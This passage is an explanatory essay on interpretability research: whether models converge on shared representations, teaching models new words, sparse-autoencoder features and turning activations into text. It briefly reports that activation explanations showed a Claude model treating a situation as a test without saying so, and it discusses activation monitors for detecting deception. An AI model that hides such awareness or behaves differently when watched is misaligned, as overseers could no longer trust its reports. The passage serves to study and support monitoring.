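Larger networks can also look more alike than they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, some similarity measures give positive scores to unrelated data when the vectors are long and the samples few, and larger models tend to have longer vectors. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

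To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times. This gives a cut-off c that unrelated data rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s - c}{1 - c},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a cut-off of 0.30 becomes 0.14. After this correction, the upward trend in measures of the overall arrangement largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

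*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between models about how items relate extends beyond close neighbours. The study linked all the items in each model's space with the shortest possible network, like a road system that connects every town using the least road. Stronger models increasingly matched in which items were linked, but much less in the lengths of the links.

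*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging result for the hypothesis. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match for a sports car may be any other vehicle, because there is nothing closer. The researchers increased the collection to 15 million. The vision model could then find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is very low but still far above chance. Agreement between two vision models stayed stable as the collection grew, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

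Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Some of this difference may come from the captions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that studies generally don't correct for which details a caption includes, which can change the measured similarity. But in Koepke and colleagues' tests, richer captions did not produce agreement on the details within categories. Any concepts that people lack are likely to involve these finer distinctions, since people already have broad categories such as cars and trees.

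### The world or the people who recorded it

People took the pictures and wrote the captions used in these comparisons, so the models could agree because they learned from the same human choices. This objection applies even to the result for colours in photographs, because engineers designed cameras to record red, green and blue to suit human eyes. A camera built for bees would also record ultraviolet. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that people may also influence how models are designed, since developers often want AI to reason as people do and may prefer designs that achieve this.

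Systems that learn without human records are a better test. AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts from self-play alone, and the protein models ESM-2 and ESM-3 shared most of their features. Chess and biology evidently lead different learners to some of the same distinctions. But the shared tasks may also explain some of the overlap, since AlphaZero had to solve the same problem as human players and both protein models predict amino acids. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do many tasks well, and say a specialised one may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

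If independently trained models converged on the same representations, there would be fewer codes unique to one model, but the shared codes could still be unfamiliar to people. For example, if two weather models trained independently both had a unit for a pattern that no meteorologist had noticed, the match would suggest that the pattern was real and could be evidence for a new concept.

Similarity also doesn't settle what a representation is about. Ice-cream sales and temperature may rank the days of a year in much the same order, even though only temperature is about weather. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a stronger account of what representations are about, based on what a system uses them to do. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers do not agree on what the models are supposed to be converging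 to.

### The case for new words

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim of Google DeepMind take the opposite view in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that people and machines share some concepts but each have others of their own, and that even concepts that seem shared may differ. If researchers label a unit "sentiment", they may stop looking for ways in which it differs from the human idea. If they used a new word, they would be more aware that they still had to find out what it means.

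The three researchers doubt that larger models will close the gap. They expect adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause large errors, to persist. They also think machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap, because people don't yet know how to do what those machines can do.

Adversarial errors and superhuman performance do not establish that machines have untranslatable concepts. An adversarial error may come from an artefact of the network, and a machine can be superhuman because it calculates faster. The best example offered, the chess experiment in which grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, is evidence of concepts people can acquire.

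They also concede that any machine concept may have a description in ordinary language, though it could be long and cumbersome. Their case for new words is mainly practical. The word "house" saves people from describing one each time, and it combines with other words, as in "houseboat". Similarly, a short name for a complicated unit would make it easier to discuss and study. This argument applies to unnamed and undiscovered concepts, even if every concept can be described in ordinary language.

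### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, with Oyvind Tafjord, tested this approach in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A neologism is a newly coined word. Their method teaches one to a language model without changing anything the model already knows:

1. The researchers choose a type of answer, such as flattering ones, and collect examples along with the model's ordinary answers to the same questions.
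2. They add a new token to the vocabulary. Its embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, such as "single".
3. They add a request to each question: "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the gap.
4. Training adjusts only the new embedding, so that the request makes the chosen type of answer more likely than the ordinary one. All the model's other parameters stay frozen.
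5. They ask the model what the new word means.
6. They replace the new word with the model's description and check whether the answers change in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

Freezing the parameters is an important control because it keeps the model's understanding of English fixed, so the new behaviour must come from the new embedding. The last step is another control, because a model can confidently give a wrong definition of a word.

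The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, with 2,100 training examples for each word and 100 separate test questions. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the training examples:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{usual}}}{x_{\text{examples}} - x_{\text{usual}}}.$$

For short answers, x is the number of words. The usual answers averaged 787 words and the examples 90, so a method that produced 438-word answers would score about 50%. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the descriptions in the table by summarizing Gemma's replies to twelve questions about each word.

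| Type of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers, and the descriptions often worked equally well. Gemma had never been given definitions of the words. But this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because each new word was in the prompt when Gemma discussed it and could change how Gemma wrote. The larger model may have inferred the word's meaning from the style of Gemma's replies. The researchers suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma used more often in those replies.

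A description can also control the measured behaviour and still be a poor translation, as the score for wrong answers shows. In that case, the description was an instruction to reply with random words, strings of characters or unhelpful fragments. Following it produced answers that were even more wrong than the examples, so it scored 127%. But the test measured only how wrong the answers were, so it couldn't distinguish plausible false answers from gibberish.

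The new words also worked in combination with each other and with ordinary English. In one experiment, the researchers taught Gemma words for answers that were short, answers that contained many numbers, and answers to which a stronger Gemini model gave a higher probability. The last is closer to a machine concept, since people have no everyday idea of what makes Gemini give a text a high probability. Gemma produced these higher-probability answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% after seeing five examples in its prompt. This shows that a model can learn to use such a distinction from one new embedding, but not whether people could learn it or put it into words.

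### Synonyms that work only for models

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for single-sentence answers. The synonym also shortened replies from the original model, which did not have the new word, from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, the model named a few ingredients and ended with "Repeat."

"Lack" also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, cutting the median reply from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models consistently but, to people, seem unrelated to that effect. Other suggestions included "unrivaled" for flattering answers and "tiny" for wrong ones, though their effects were much smaller.

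The choice of word matters, since asking for a "text" answer closed 60% of the gap to single-sentence answers, while asking for a "record" answer closed none of it. These results for other suggestions only partly test whether any strange word in that position would shorten a reply. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so their agreement may reflect similar training.

Neologism learning could reveal more if researchers started from an unexplained feature. They could train a new word on inputs that activate the feature, ask the model to describe the word, and test the description on new inputs. If every description failed this test but the word still worked, the feature might represent a concept that is hard to translate.

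### Features that nearly match a letter

Zhang and colleagues studied a completely clear human concept, the first letter of a token. Identifying it is harder for a language model than for a person, because the model receives "bean" as a numbered unit and has to learn its spelling indirectly. The researchers looked in each of 36 sparse autoencoders trained on the model Gemma-2-2B for a feature matching each of the 26 letters, which gave 936 autoencoder-letter pairs. For each letter, they chose the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter.

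Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter, and none matched exactly. In 55% of the pairings, the feature was broader than its letter, typically covering 97% of the letter's tokens but active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The feature for B, for instance, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". Choosing the feature with the best overall fit instead left the 5% unchanged.

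The extra tokens often had the letter as their second character, so the researchers summarised the typical feature as "the letter near the start". That would be an unnamed concept, but the phrase is only approximate. They tried four simple descriptions and a rule written by a language model, but typical F₁ scores were only 0.55 to 0.65. Language also mattered, as the feature for B missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber".

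Near misses like these are easy to overlook. The language model's rule for B scored 0.93 on a sample of tokens it had not seen, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The difference comes from how researchers choose the sample. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a description accepts 95 of those but also 5% of the others. A balanced test, with 100 tokens from each group, produces only five false matches, so the F₁ score is 0.95. The full vocabulary produces 495 false matches, and the score falls to 0.28.

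Some relations between features also differed from human categories. Words beginning with "tw" are a subset of words beginning with T, but the feature for "tw" could fall under the feature for W, because W is also near the start of the word. The features for weekdays often did not fall under the feature for time. Other relations matched human categories. For example, the features for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. When the upper feature was specific, 70% of such pairs passed a test of whether one was a kind of the other.

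Some of the mismatch comes from the sparse autoencoders used to extract the features. One type closely matched letters in 9% of pairings and the other in 2%, although both analysed the same model. The model may therefore represent the first letter more cleanly than the features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, study the model's own neurons instead and find that people can describe them concisely and predict their activity. Even so, one of their examples, a neuron for Colorado, has a rare second role involving tornadoes that a label based on its usual behaviour would miss.

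Overlaps between features can represent ideas that neither feature represents alone. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of features that were often active together and found a good description for 37 of the overlaps. They call seven of the 37 new concepts. In one of the seven, a feature for forms of "add" overlapped with a feature for verbs of sorting, and the shared tokens were verbs such as "insert", "attach" and "delete". The combination may be new relative to the two features, but people already group these verbs as ways of editing a list.

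### Turning activations into text

Newer tools write sentences about activations instead of labelling features one at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first, V, turns an activation vector h into text. The second, R, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. In simplified form, reinforcement learning reduces

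$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2.$$

If the text leaves out something important, R can't rebuild the vector accurately. Rebuilding the vector is a stronger test than asking a model to describe a feature, because the description must contain information R can use. In tests on three Claude models, the explanations became more informative during training and could include, for example, a user's occupation when the conversation implied it.

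The tool also helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some explanations indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test without writing this in its output. The researchers supported such findings with other methods, which is necessary because training does not directly reward faithful or readable explanations. V and R could in principle start using words with meanings only they share, as Facebook's negotiation agents did. They start as copies of a model that writes English, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

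The Jacobian lens instead estimates how activations at an inner layer affect the model's output, and lists the words they make more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that filters out spurious words and more reliably reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The list can contain only existing tokens, so a concept without a word would have to appear as a mixture of nearby words. A filter that makes the list easier to read could remove some of the words that hint at such a concept.

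In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could have an effect within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team considers translating activations into text tractable and already uses it in monitoring, but does not think it reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A monitor can be useful if it catches familiar dangers, such as an intention to deceive, even when it misses other information in the activations.

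### What a description leaves out

A fluent description of a feature is poor evidence that the description is accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a language model wrote a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% passed a test on new tokens. The model also judged whether overlaps captured what two features had in common. It said yes for 38% of the overlaps with good descriptions and 37% of the rest, so its answers were almost unrelated to the quality of the descriptions.

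Accurate rebuilding is better evidence, but it isn't proof either. R could perfectly rebuild an activation vector from a text that listed every number in it, but no reader would understand that text. To count as a translation for people, a description has to help them sort new cases or predict what the model will do.

Researchers could measure what the text misses by replacing the original activations with the rebuilt ones and seeing how much worse the model predicts. Suppose its loss is 2.0 bits per token with the original activations, 2.6 with the rebuilt ones and 5.0 with uninformative ones. The text then preserves (5.0 − 2.6)/(5.0 − 2.0), or 80%, of the activations' benefit to prediction. If longer texts raised the figure to 95% and further length didn't help, the remaining 5% would be what these descriptions fail to capture.

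A residue could have several ordinary causes. V might omit information that English could express, R might decode a good description incorrectly, or the activations might contain details that matter only for one input. Researchers could train new versions of both networks, have people write the descriptions, and check whether the residue helps with data from another source. A residue that remained after these checks would be a serious candidate for an untranslatable concept. It would not amount to an untranslatable language, because Davidson's argument allows a single unit to be untranslatable while the rest of the code is clear.

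People might still learn the concept from examples. Researchers could show one group cases sorted by the residue and another group cases sorted at random, then ask both to sort new ones. If the first group did better, the concept would be learnable without a description. None of the studies above has taken a residue through all these steps.
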